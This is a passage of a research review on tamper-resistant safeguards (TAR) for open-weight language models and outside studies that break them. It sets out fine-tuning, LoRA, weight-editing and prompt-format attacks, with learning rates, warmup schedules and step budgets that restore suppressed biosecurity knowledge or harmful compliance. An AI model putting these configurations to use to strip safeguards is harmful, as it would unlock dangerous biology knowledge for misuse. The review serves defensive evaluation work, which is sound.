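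The developers measured general ability with a reduced MMLU that left out the subjects closest to biosecurity, so they could not have detected the problem with it. They therefore treated harmless biology as knowledge neither to suppress nor to keep.

### Losses in mathematics, programming and refusals

The damage extended beyond biology. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on all three models, five times each. They tried every test with and without a start-of-text token and reported the result more favorable to the model. The last two rows give the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, so lower is better there.

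| Test | Unprotected model | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful, informative answers) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
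| HEx-PHI (harmful requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

TAR-Bio-v2 scored 94% lower than the unprotected model on GSM8K and 61% lower on HumanEval, but its margin above random guessing on MMLU was only 26% smaller. This is probably because MMLU only requires the model to rank four letters at a single position, while GSM8K and HumanEval require it to write a solution, where one bad token can make the rest wrong.

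Judging by the sample output, formatting is unlikely to explain most of the GSM8K loss. It could explain part of it, since the scoring program looks for the final number after a fixed marker. In the sample, TAR-Bio-v2 was given a problem about a woman who sells duck eggs. It began with her name and the correct number of eggs, then produced unrelated word fragments. Qi and colleagues note that another research group had seen the same kind of collapse in TAR checkpoints.

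These scores come from the prompt format in which TAR-Bio-v2 did better. When the prompt began with a start-of-text token, which many programs add automatically, it scored 0.1% on GSM8K and 0.0% on HumanEval, while the unprotected model still scored 70.9% and 54.5%. TAR-Bio-v2's MMLU score was 54.7% with the token and 55.0% without it, so MMLU did not reflect the drop from solving a fifth of the programming problems to solving none.

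The increase in harmful compliance is a more serious side effect for a safety method. Of the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, the model gave fully harmful answers to about 62, up from about 14. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR's training may have caused the model to forget some of its earlier refusal training, as ordinary fine-tuning can. This affects anyone who uses the released checkpoint, even if they don't attack it.

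These costs may not be inherent to TAR. The developers trained both checkpoints with the same method and settings, yet TAR-Bio-v2 did much better than TAR-Bio-v1 on BBH and HumanEval and complied with fewer harmful requests, though its mathematics scores barely recovered. If cleaning the retain set produced these improvements, better data might reduce the damage further.

### The developers' evidence of usefulness

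The developers had acknowledged the loss of general ability. When Mantas Mazeika presented the work of Tamirisa and colleagues in October 2024, he said that performance on MMLU declined. In their paper, the developers call the trade-off modest and compare it to the accuracy that image classifiers lose when trained to resist adversarial examples. Their MMLU scores for TAR-Bio-v2 and the unprotected model are close to the outside group's.

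Fine-tuning TAR-Bio-v2 on economics text raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% while barely changing its WMDP-Bio score. This suggests that people could still adapt the model and that the safeguard can survive some ordinary fine-tuning. But the economics questions also came from MMLU, so neither result tests whether the model can write a coherent paragraph. Judged by both sets of tests, TAR-Bio-v2 could still choose among answers reasonably well, but would have been a poor choice for most of the writing, mathematics or programming that people use chat models for.

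### Whether the knowledge was removed

A score of 25% on WMDP-Bio does not by itself show whether a model no longer contains the knowledge, contains it but does not use it under test conditions, or is too damaged to answer questions of any kind.

Before an attack, TAR-Bio-v2 answers 55% of MMLU questions correctly, so it can follow a multiple-choice question and rank the answer letters sensibly. General damage therefore does not explain its low score on biosecurity questions. TAR lowered accuracy on those questions much more than on others, as its developers intended.

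The prompt tests showed that TAR-Bio-v1 retained the knowledge. The evidence for TAR-Bio-v2 is less direct, since no prompt format the group tried brought the knowledge out. Its full replies are also hard to interpret, because a model that garbles its biology answers will score poorly even if it retains the knowledge. The better evidence is that the group largely restored TAR-Bio-v2's score by fine-tuning it on retain-set text. The contamination cannot explain that result, because it was in the instruction-following data, while the attack used only passages from the Pile.

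Qi and colleagues propose a general test based on this reasoning. If a model has truly unlearned a subject, training it on unrelated text should not bring the knowledge back. The test can refute a claim of unlearning but cannot prove one, since a different text or learning rate might still restore the knowledge. They also note that Łucki and colleagues found, at about the same time, that other unlearning methods similarly hid knowledge.

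TAR's training objective gives no particular reason to expect removal of the knowledge. It rewards the model for spreading its probability evenly over all possible next tokens after a simulated attack, which a model can do just as well by blocking the knowledge as by losing it. The developers mostly called their aim "knowledge restriction", which does not require removal, although they also described the result as a tamper-resistant unlearning safeguard. The distinction matters in practice if unlocking the knowledge takes an attacker less work than teaching it to a new model. With TAR-Bio-v2, 1,000 steps of training on the retain set were enough to unlock it.

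General damage becomes a more plausible explanation for a low score after an attack, since Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that models that withstand an attack also lose accuracy on harmless subjects. The safeguard has worked in such a run, but if the model's MMLU score has also fallen to near 25%, it is impossible to tell from the WMDP score how much biology knowledge remains in the weights.

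## Comparative studies that put many defenses through the same attacks

Attacks on TAR alone cannot show whether its failures come from faults in the method or from a weakness shared by every safeguard added to a finished model. In 2025 and 2026, several groups compared defenses under the same conditions. Of the six studies discussed here, three attacked checkpoints released by TAR's developers, one trained its own TAR models, and two did not test TAR. The attacks overcame nearly every defense. TAR often resisted better than the other defenses, but it did unusual damage to the models it protected.

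### Searching for the strongest attack

*TamperBench* searches for attack configurations instead of using a fixed list. For almost every pair of model and attack, it tries 40 configurations, using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. The search can set the learning rate anywhere from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, choose a constant or cosine schedule, train for 16 to 1,024 steps, and change the prompt format or the size of the LoRA matrices. It does not vary warmup for attacks, although Qi and colleagues defeated TAR with a schedule that included a longer warmup.

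The study measures harmful compliance, not knowledge of biology. A judge called StrongREJECT scores each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The researchers count an attack only if the model keeps at least 90% of its pre-attack score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices. They report the most harmful configuration that meets this condition. Without it, the search sometimes produced models that complied with everything but had little ability left. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

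The main comparison covers 21 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different defenses. For these, the team used the weights released by each defense's developers. Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful material, two fine-tune it on harmless text, and one alters its internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

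Every model failed against at least one attack, with a worst-case score above 0.74. The unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.88. TAR lowered this by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the five defenses. The attacked TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the unprotected model, so TAR had some lasting effect even though a program had tuned the attacks to each model.

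However, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the unprotected model scored about 45%. Formatting explains part of the loss, because the TAR model gave no answer letter in 22% of its replies, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 24%. The 90% condition was also easy for an attacked TAR model to meet, since it had to score only about 16%. The most harmful TAR model was therefore probably much less useful to an attacker than the most harmful versions of the other models, but TAR had already made the model much less useful to everyone else too.

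*TamperBench* does not name the TAR checkpoint it tested, and the developers released separate models for restricted knowledge and for refusals. The paper compares the loss of ability with a fall in MMLU from 67.3% to 54.7%, which is the developers' result for TAR-Bio-v2. If the team used that checkpoint, it measured refusals in a model whose tamper-resistance training covered only biology.

The team also retrained seven defenses, including TAR, on three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Four of the other defenses changed the average by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, and attackers could still raise average harmfulness to 0.70 or more.

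A flawed copy of TAR could make the defense look weaker than it is, so the team tested its version with the five refusal attacks from the TAR paper. Average harmfulness was 0.717, compared with 0.760 for the unprotected model. This small benefit is consistent with the developers' own weak result on refusals.

Default settings could also put a defense at a disadvantage, so the team searched for better settings for Booster and a simplified TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64. The tuned versions did better against a weak attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for instance, the simplified TAR reduced harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full LoRA attack, every version still ended with a harmfulness score of 0.82 or higher.

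### Tests of restricted knowledge

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how TAR compares at its main task, suppressing knowledge of a subject, which tests of refusals can't show. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight checkpoints from each, and added the released TAR-Bio-v2, for a total of 65 models. They used eleven attacks on these models, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or the model's internal activations.

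The table shows some of their results. WMDP-Bio and MMLU scores are percentages, MT-Bench scores are out of ten, and each attack column shows the result of the most successful attack of its kind.

| Method | WMDP-Bio, no attack | After prompt attack | After tampering | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
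| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

In Che's study, the strongest tampering attack for TAR recovered about 24% of the gap between guessing and the unprotected model's score, compared with 71% for RMU and 91% for Representation Rerouting. TAR therefore resisted these attacks far better than the other methods. *Deep Ignorance* later cited the study, along with Qi and colleagues, as evidence that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, but Che's results do not support that reading.

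Che and colleagues' results do support the complaint about garbled output. The TAR model scored 1.2 out of ten on MT-Bench, which means it could barely hold a conversation, and they confirmed this by reading its replies. They report each method's best checkpoint but don't say whether TAR's was the released model or one they had trained. Its WMDP-Bio and MMLU scores are very close to those of TAR-Bio-v2, so it may well have been the released one.

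TAR probably succeeded in large part because the attacks were short. Che's fine-tuning attacks lasted at most 16 steps, which was enough to undo the other methods. TAR's training had simulated 64-step attacks, and its developers' later tests suggest that its resistance usually lasts several hundred steps. This comparison shows that TAR makes short attacks much harder, but it provides little evidence about the 1,000-step attacks that other researchers used successfully.

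Despite its resistance, TAR came last in the study's overall ranking. Che and colleagues rank methods by an "unlearning score", which is

(fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in usefulness) / (original WMDP-Bio − 0.25)

Usefulness is a weighted average in which MT-Bench counts for half, and MMLU and AGIEval, another set of exam questions, count for a quarter each. For TAR, WMDP-Bio fell by 0.42 and usefulness by 0.38, so the score was (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or about 0.09. The formula uses only scores from before an attack, so it measures how cleanly a method suppresses knowledge but not how long the suppression lasts. Representation Rerouting could therefore come first, with 0.96, despite losing most of its protection in 16 steps.

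The study also proposes tampering for evaluating models whose weights will stay private. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so a failed prompt attack is weak evidence that the knowledge is inaccessible. For the best checkpoint of each of the eight methods, tampering always recovered more knowledge than the best prompt attack. Across the models, the success of fine-tuning attacks also correlated with the success of prompt attacks that the defenses had not trained against. A developer could therefore use a short fine-tuning run as a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might recover.

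### A single score for safety and ability

Another workshop study tried to combine resistance and damage in one number. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and calculate

score at step t = (1 − WMDP-Bio accuracy) × general ability

General ability is average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. The final result, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under this curve. The published values all lie between 0 and 1, so they appear to be averages over the run.

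For example, suppose a model has a safety of 0.75 and an ability of 0.60 at the start, 0.70 and 0.60 after 250 steps, and 0.40 and 0.55 after 500 steps. Multiplying safety by ability gives 0.45, 0.42 and 0.22. The average is (0.45 + 0.42) / 2 = 0.435 over the first half and (0.42 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.32 over the second, and the final score is their mean, about 0.38. A model that lost its safeguard at step 50 would score lower even if it ended in the same state, a difference that testing only the final model would not show.

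Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models with four attacks adapted from the TAR paper. TAR came last, scoring 0.145 (0.161 in their discussion of the results). Their sample configuration identifies the checkpoint as TAR-Bio-v2. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no defense against tampering, came first with 0.358.

TAR's average safety was 0.917, which implies that it answered about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was probably producing many replies without a usable answer, which the test counted as safe. Its average ability was 0.144, also below what guessing usually gives. If every test offered four choices, a model that picked letters at random would score higher than TAR, at 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19.

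The low score is thus good evidence that the model collapses under attack, as TAR's developers had acknowledged, but much weaker evidence about whether an attacker could recover the knowledge.

The rest of the ranking is also hard to interpret. An undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316, between a model with latent adversarial training (0.321) and one with Representation Rerouting (0.297). Changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than the gap between it and either of the other two. Che and colleagues class the Representation Rerouting checkpoint in the sample configuration as a defense against jailbreaks, so there is no particular reason to expect it to do poorly on biology questions.

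### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Attack length varied greatly between these studies, and it can determine which defense looks best. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the main variable. Qi and colleagues had shown that details such as the seed and schedule could overturn a defense's reported results. Zloczower's group asked how much protection would remain if a defense worked against a given attack and the attacker then continued.

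They began by sorting fifteen defenses by purpose. Some, including TAR, try to keep the model from learning harmful behavior. Others let it learn but try to make its general ability collapse in the process. The group then sorted the same defenses by how their training objective represents the attacker:

| What the training protects against | Defenses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to weights or activations | 6 | Vaccine, VAA, LoX |
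| Use of the model's present representations of harmful text | 1 | RepNoise |
| A simulated attack | 5 | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Harmful learning that leaves general ability intact | 2 | SEAM, SDD |

The fifteenth, KT-IPA, combines the representation-based approach with simulated attacks. Like TAR, the other defenses that simulate attacks use one term for the released model and another that penalizes a bad result after the simulated attack. In Booster, that result is progress in learning harmful answers.

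The group applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models with seven or eight billion weights, but did not run TAR. They then fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful requests and answers, making three passes through the data in batches of eight, or 3,375 steps. The learning rate rose over the first 337 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. They tried three peak rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, for a total of 72 runs on defended models. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT and general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

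Harmfulness ended higher than it started in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372. The smallest rise was only 0.022, so some defenses barely weakened. After three passes through the data at the highest learning rate, all six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

Some attacks also made the model less capable. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while the ability score dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. The resulting model would be of little use to an attacker. In other cases the attack did not reduce ability. On Llama-2-7B-chat with the Vaccine defense, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and ability also improved.

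Only one defense, VAA, withstood the attacks, keeping harmfulness on Zephyr-7B-β at or below 0.069 throughout, at every learning rate. The defended model started with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one, so this defense also reduced ability. Each run used a single seed, and the results of the TAR attacks varied greatly with the seed, so another run might have broken VAA.

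Zloczower and colleagues attribute the erosion to the limits of each defense's model of the attacker. Training protects the region around the released weights or the path of a short simulated attack, but anyone who controls the weights can move them out of that region. TAR's plateau is consistent with this explanation. It grew longer when TAR's developers simulated longer attacks, and it ended after about 500 steps in the attack they repeated.

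The explanation is plausible but very general. Every defense trained in finite time has a finite model of the attacker, so the explanation implies that all of them eventually fail, but not when. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model, rather than after a delay. Those defenses may have had little resistance to erode. Booster and CTRAP, the two tested defenses that simulate attacks, simulate a single step, so their results are only indirect evidence about TAR.

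### Comparing attack budgets

Reported attack lengths are hard to compare because a step can process one passage or more than a hundred. *Deep Ignorance* collects the largest budgets from earlier work on recovering biology knowledge. These are some of its entries, with each maximum listed separately, so the numbers in a row may come from different runs:

| Study | Steps | Batch size | Distinct examples |
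|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 54,258 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 50,000 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 10,000 | 16 | 80,000 |

Łucki's attack uses one passage per step, so its 3,000 steps cover 3,000 passages, while the 1,000 steps of Qi and colleagues cover up to 64,000. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* runs for 10,000 steps, ten times as many as Qi's, but its 160,000 passages are only two and a half times Qi's maximum.

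The entry for TAR comes from the revised paper. In August 2024, TAR's developers had also reported two attacks of 5,000 steps with batches of 64, or 320,000 passages each. By that count, both were larger than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, although the passages may have been shorter. Yet a different schedule defeated TAR in 1,000 steps, so even a large attack is a weak test if its configuration is ineffective.

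*TamperBench* notes that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, far more than the several hundred that outside testers have found.

### Filtering the data before pretraining

TAR tries to block access to knowledge that a model already has. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes an attempt to keep models from learning that knowledge at all. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

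Their filter begins with a list of specialist terms. The stricter version removes every document that contains at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small language model reviews the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restores those that look harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, and the team found no loss of general ability on its tests.

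The team attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, in two full-parameter runs and two LoRA runs. The attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The filtered models held up much better than models protected by circuit breaking (also called Representation Rerouting), with or without latent adversarial training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore biology knowledge in the filtered models.

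One would expect this if fine-tuning usually uncovers knowledge the model already has. If the model never had the knowledge, the attacker has to supply it. The team argues that getting good text may then become the main obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

The researchers did not run TAR because they thought it needed a lot of compute and was delicate, and earlier studies had found that it damaged models. Their claim to exceed earlier defenses by more than a factor of ten therefore rests on a comparison with circuit breaking. They describe the version of circuit breaking with latent adversarial training as similar to TAR, but it trains against altered activations instead of fine-tuned weights, so it is not a very good substitute.

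The work also found that some WMDP-Bio questions can be guessed from the answer choices. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, and three larger models all answered 32% of the questions correctly from the choices alone. This helps explain why the strictly filtered model still scored 39.9% before any attack, compared with 52.8% for the unfiltered one. On the 868 questions left after the team removed the guessable ones, the two models scored 34.7% and 43.2%.

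Because of this shortcut, a model that reaches 45% after an attack, as TAR did in one of the developers' 2024 tests, may have recovered some knowledge of biology or only the ability to exploit the wording of the answers. Qi and colleagues reached scores above 60%, which is well beyond what choosing the longest answer can achieve.

Filtering has limits of its own:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.
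- It seems to work for detailed knowledge and not for general behavior. Filtering toxic text, for example, has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic.
- The developer has to decide before pretraining, so the method cannot protect a model that already exists.
- The tested models were weak by current standards and had no chat training.

The researchers also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large attack in absolute terms.

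### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two alternatives to fine-tuning that take less compute, using models trained to refuse harmful requests. One directly edits the weights to weaken refusal, and the other steers the beginning of the model's reply. The researchers did not test a released TAR checkpoint. They trained their own TAR models, mostly with 4 to 16 simulated attack steps instead of the developers' 64.

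In the paper's main comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, editing the weights raised the share of harmful answers on one test from 13% to 85% for the ordinary model, from 2% to 73% for SEAM (a defense meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model), and from 5% to 26% for TAR. TAR looked much stronger here, but in another experiment with the same base model and source of test questions but a different set-up, the edit succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. In the main set-up, the TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, about 20 points below the ordinary model.

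The paper also compares five defenses under one fine-tuning attack. After the attack, the ordinary model gave harmful answers to 76.6% of requests and the TAR model to 50.4%, while models with the other four defenses ranged from 56.8% to 75.8%. As in Che's tests, TAR was the most effective defense but fell far short of stopping the attack.

Kuo and colleagues attribute the success of these attacks to knowledge that remains in the weights after a model learns to refuse. Adding the weight-editing attack to the training of some models helped, but no combination of defenses stopped the attack completely.

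### Whether the weakness is particular to TAR

Other defenses that developers add after pretraining share TAR's vulnerability to a determined attacker. This holds whether or not they train against simulated attacks, for both restricted knowledge and refusals, and on several model families. TAR is, if anything, one of the stronger methods, at least against short or standard attacks. If its developers had chosen another published approach in 2024, outside testers would very likely have broken that too.

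TAR damaged its model's general ability more than most other methods did. In Che's comparison, six of the seven other unlearning methods kept an MT-Bench score of at least 6.8, while TAR's fell to 1.2. This makes TAR's favorable results harder to interpret, because a model that can hardly write a coherent answer may also be harder to restore. Among defenses added after pretraining, the two clearest cases of lasting resistance were TAR in Che's tests and VAA on Zephyr, and both involved models that had lost much of their ability before the attack began.

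Damage alone does not make a model resistant, however. In *TamperBench*, CTRL and T-Vaccine ruined the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores but gave little protection. TAR's training therefore seems to do more than damage the model, but none of these studies measures how much more. Measuring this would require comparing TAR with other defenses at the same level of general ability, using attacks that include a long warmup and several seeds.

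The contrast with filtering suggests that defenses added later share the weakness because they leave most of what the model learned in pretraining in place. The evidence is not conclusive, since the filtered models differ from the TAR checkpoints in size, training data and general ability, and none of these studies put both through the same attack. But it agrees with the earlier finding that training on text outside the restricted subject could largely restore TAR-Bio-v2's biology score. If this explanation is right, a better list of simulated attackers could make TAR's safeguard last longer, but an attacker would still only need to uncover knowledge the model already has rather than teach it.

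## What the stated threat model covered, before and after revision

An attack counts as a failure of TAR only if its developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had claimed that TAR would withstand it, and they changed that claim. They posted the first version of their paper on 1 August 2024 and the fourth on 10 February 2025. Qi and colleagues published their re-evaluation in December 2024, so they could test only the earlier claim, and almost all of their attacks fell within it. It is harder to decide how those attacks bear on the revised claim, partly because the developers measured the attacker's budget in training steps, and the computation in a step varies widely.

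### How the wording changed

| | August 2024 paper | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance claimed in the abstract | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
| Example of the attacker's budget | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Biosecurity attacks tested | 28 | 26 |
| Conclusion in the abstract | Tamper-resistance is a tractable problem | Progress on tamper-resistance is possible |
| LoRA | Breaks the safeguard | "Varying robustness" |
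| Prompt-based attacks | Not expressly excluded | Expressly excluded |

The abstract that Tamirisa and colleagues presented at ICLR in April 2025 has narrower wording. The most important change is from thousands of fine-tuning steps to hundreds, which takes the 1,000-step attacks out of the headline claim. The new abstract also concludes only that progress on the problem is possible, whereas the earlier one called the problem tractable, which suggests that a solution is within reach.

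Tamirisa and colleagues did not carry the change through the whole paper. In the revised analysis section, they still call tamper-resistance "a tractable problem" and say the training aims to stop adversaries "with large compute budgets", though five hundred steps is a small budget by any ordinary measure.

The August paper was more cautious in its appendix than in its abstract. In the abstract, the developers wrote that adversaries could not remove the safeguard even after thousands of steps. In the appendix's limitations section, they wrote that tamper-resistance raises adversaries' initial costs but that adversaries can eventually get around it, and that it should supplement other measures.

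The difference could matter legally. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that American tort law requires AI developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a company may be liable if its model is easy to modify for critical harm. Qi and colleagues make a similar point, citing California's proposed bill SB 1047 and draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company could use a published claim of tamper-resistance as evidence that it had been careful. A claim that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards would be much stronger evidence than a claim that the safeguards withstood most of the 500-step attacks tested.

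### Five parts of a threat model

A threat model for fine-tuning attacks has to specify at least how much computation, which tools, and what data the attacker can use, how many tries they get, and what result counts as success. The developers specified only some of these.

| | August 2024 paper | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | "Reasonable" limits, such as 1,000 to 5,000 steps | "Reasonable" limits, such as 500 steps |
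| Tools | Changes to the weights, with only fine-tuning in the tests | Fine-tuning only |
| Data | No limit stated | No limit stated |
| Number of tries | No limit stated | No limit stated |
| Success | A worse safety score, with no threshold | A worse safety score, with no threshold |

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* specifies the attacker's budget more clearly than the rest of the threat model, but it gives the number of steps only as an example. It also assumes that the attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the computation used for pretraining, because someone with that much could train a model without safeguards. It doesn't say where between those two amounts an attack stops being reasonable.

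The developers' early descriptions of the attacker's tools were broad. Presenting the work of Tamirisa and colleagues in October 2024, Mantas Mazeika defined tampering as any attack that perturbs or edits the weights, with fine-tuning as one kind. That definition would include pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and direct edits that weaken refusals, but the developers tested neither. The revised paper limits its scope to fine-tuning adversaries, which fits the evidence better. It doesn't specify which kinds of fine-tuning, so LoRA and unusual learning-rate schedules are still in scope.

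The threat model does not restrict the attacker's data, and the test suite implies that the attacker can have almost any data. It includes attacks with forget-set text, retain-set text, and biology text that TAR's training never used. The threat model also does not mention a limit on the number of tries. In the revised tests, the developers ran each attack three times to get a better average, and did not suggest that an attacker would stop after three.

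The threat model's most serious omission is a success criterion. For restricted knowledge, the developers measure safety by the model's error rate on WMDP questions, and they call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the error rate stays high after "a broad range of strong" attacks. They give no number for "high" and don't say what proportion of attacks counts as "broad". Only two of the 28 attacks in the August suite used LoRA, so TAR could fail against LoRA and still meet this definition. But that failure would contradict the claim in the August abstract, because an adversary could use LoRA to remove the safeguard.

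Partial recoveries are ambiguous too. In August, the developers' plain attack had raised the model's score to about 45%, which is 44% of the way from the score expected from guessing to the unprotected model's score. Readers could conclude either that the safeguard mostly held or that the attack recovered nearly half of what it was protecting.

### Where each break falls

The next table classifies the six ways outside researchers got past TAR or its tests. "Inside" means that the stated threat model allowed the method, whether or not the developers had tested it.

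| Break | August 2024 paper | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | Inside | Undetermined |
| LoRA | Inside | Inside |
| Longer warmup with cosine decay | Inside | Undetermined |
| Retain-set text with the new schedule | Inside | Outside |
| Different training code | Inside | Undetermined |
| Changed prompt format | Undetermined | Mostly outside |

The threat model in the August paper clearly covers the five fine-tuning breaks. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps, the bottom of the developers' range, and used a peak learning rate that the developers had used themselves. Even if the budget is a total over all tries, it allows the attack with new seeds, because five runs of 1,000 steps add up to 5,000. The retain-set attack needed more computation per step than the plain attack, but its total of about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations is well below the 4.4 × 10¹⁸ that 5,000 steps of the plain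 attack would take.

The developers had never tested a 100-step warmup, but their threat model allowed it. A threat model describes what attackers may do, and a test suite covers only a sample of those attacks. If an attack outside the sample succeeds, the claim of tamper resistance was wrong for that attack, even if the developers tested in good faith. Qi and colleagues write that they strictly kept their attacks within the original threat model, which is a fair description of their fine-tuning attacks on TAR.

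It is harder to tell whether the revised paper's threat model covers 1,000-step attacks. The developers describe the adversary as "compute-bounded" and give 500 steps as an example of a compute limit, but steps are a poor measure of computation. Two of their own 500-step attacks use batches of 128 passages, so each processes 64,000 passages, as many as a 1,000-step attack with batches of 64.

If the revised threat model limits computation, an attacker can run the critics' longer-warmup attack within that limit by halving the batch size and doubling the number of steps. One of the attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated with new seeds used even less computation. With batches of 32, its 1,000 steps took about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, the same as 500 steps of the plain attack, and its best run passed 60% on WMDP-Bio. If the threat model limits the number of updates instead, both attacks are too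 long. Whether it covers the attacks with different training code also depends on which limit applies, since it never ruled out changing the code. The retain-set attack exceeds either limit, and takes roughly twice the computation of the developers' own 500-step version.

LoRA remains within the stated threat model because the revised suite still includes two LoRA attacks, now 500 steps long. The developers acknowledge uneven results against this family of methods, so the only dispute here is how much that weakness matters.

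The prompt tests differ from the other five because nobody altered the weights. In the revised paper, the developers say that they did not consider "jailbreaking" adversaries and that TAR does not explicitly train against them. They recommend defending against both kinds of attack in future work. This boundary reasonably excludes someone who searches for a cunning prompt to extract biology knowledge. It fits the prompt tests less well, because Qi and colleagues put the questions to TAR-Bio-v1 in the chat format that Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally receives, which is hardly an attack. The developers' stated goals also include a high safety score for the released model before any tampering, and the prompt tests cast doubt on that score. TAR-Bio-v2 no longer had the weakness, so whether these tests count as jailbreaking matters mainly for judging the August results.

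### Whether anyone has tested the 500-step claim

Qi and colleagues ran all six of their configurations for 1,000 steps, so they did not directly test the claim that TAR withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning. The midpoint of a 1,000-step run can't stand in for a 500-step attack, because under a cosine schedule the shorter attack would lower the learning rate sooner.

Rosati and colleagues came closest to an independent test when they ran ordinary AdamW attacks on a TAR model as part of their work on convergence rates. At four learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, the attacks raised the model's score on WMDP-Bio above 60% in 66 to 126 steps, averaged over three seeds. Three of these rates are lower than any used in the biosecurity model's training, and the developers had warned that resistance to unfamiliar learning rates was uneven. The fourth lies between the two rates they trained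 against. Taken at face value, the result at that fourth rate refutes the 500-step claim for an attack well inside the revised threat model.

TAR seems to hold for 500 steps against attacks that closely resemble the developers' own, but to fail much sooner against at least one that doesn't. In Dahlgren and Muhamed's 500-step attacks, adapted from the TAR paper, the model largely stopped working and its biosecurity score stayed low. The early failure conflicts with the developers' 500-step plateau, and nobody has explained the difference, so it would be better to have a replication before relying on that result completely.

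None of these studies tried the 100-step warmup in a 500-step run. A rough calculation suggests that it might succeed early. In Rosati and colleagues' attacks at 5 × 10⁻⁶, 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate came to between 0.0006 and 0.0007 when the model passed 60%. (At 3 × 10⁻⁵ it was about 0.002.) With a 100-step warmup to 2 × 10⁻⁵, the sum of the learning rates after n steps is

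2 × 10⁻⁵ × n(n + 1)/200

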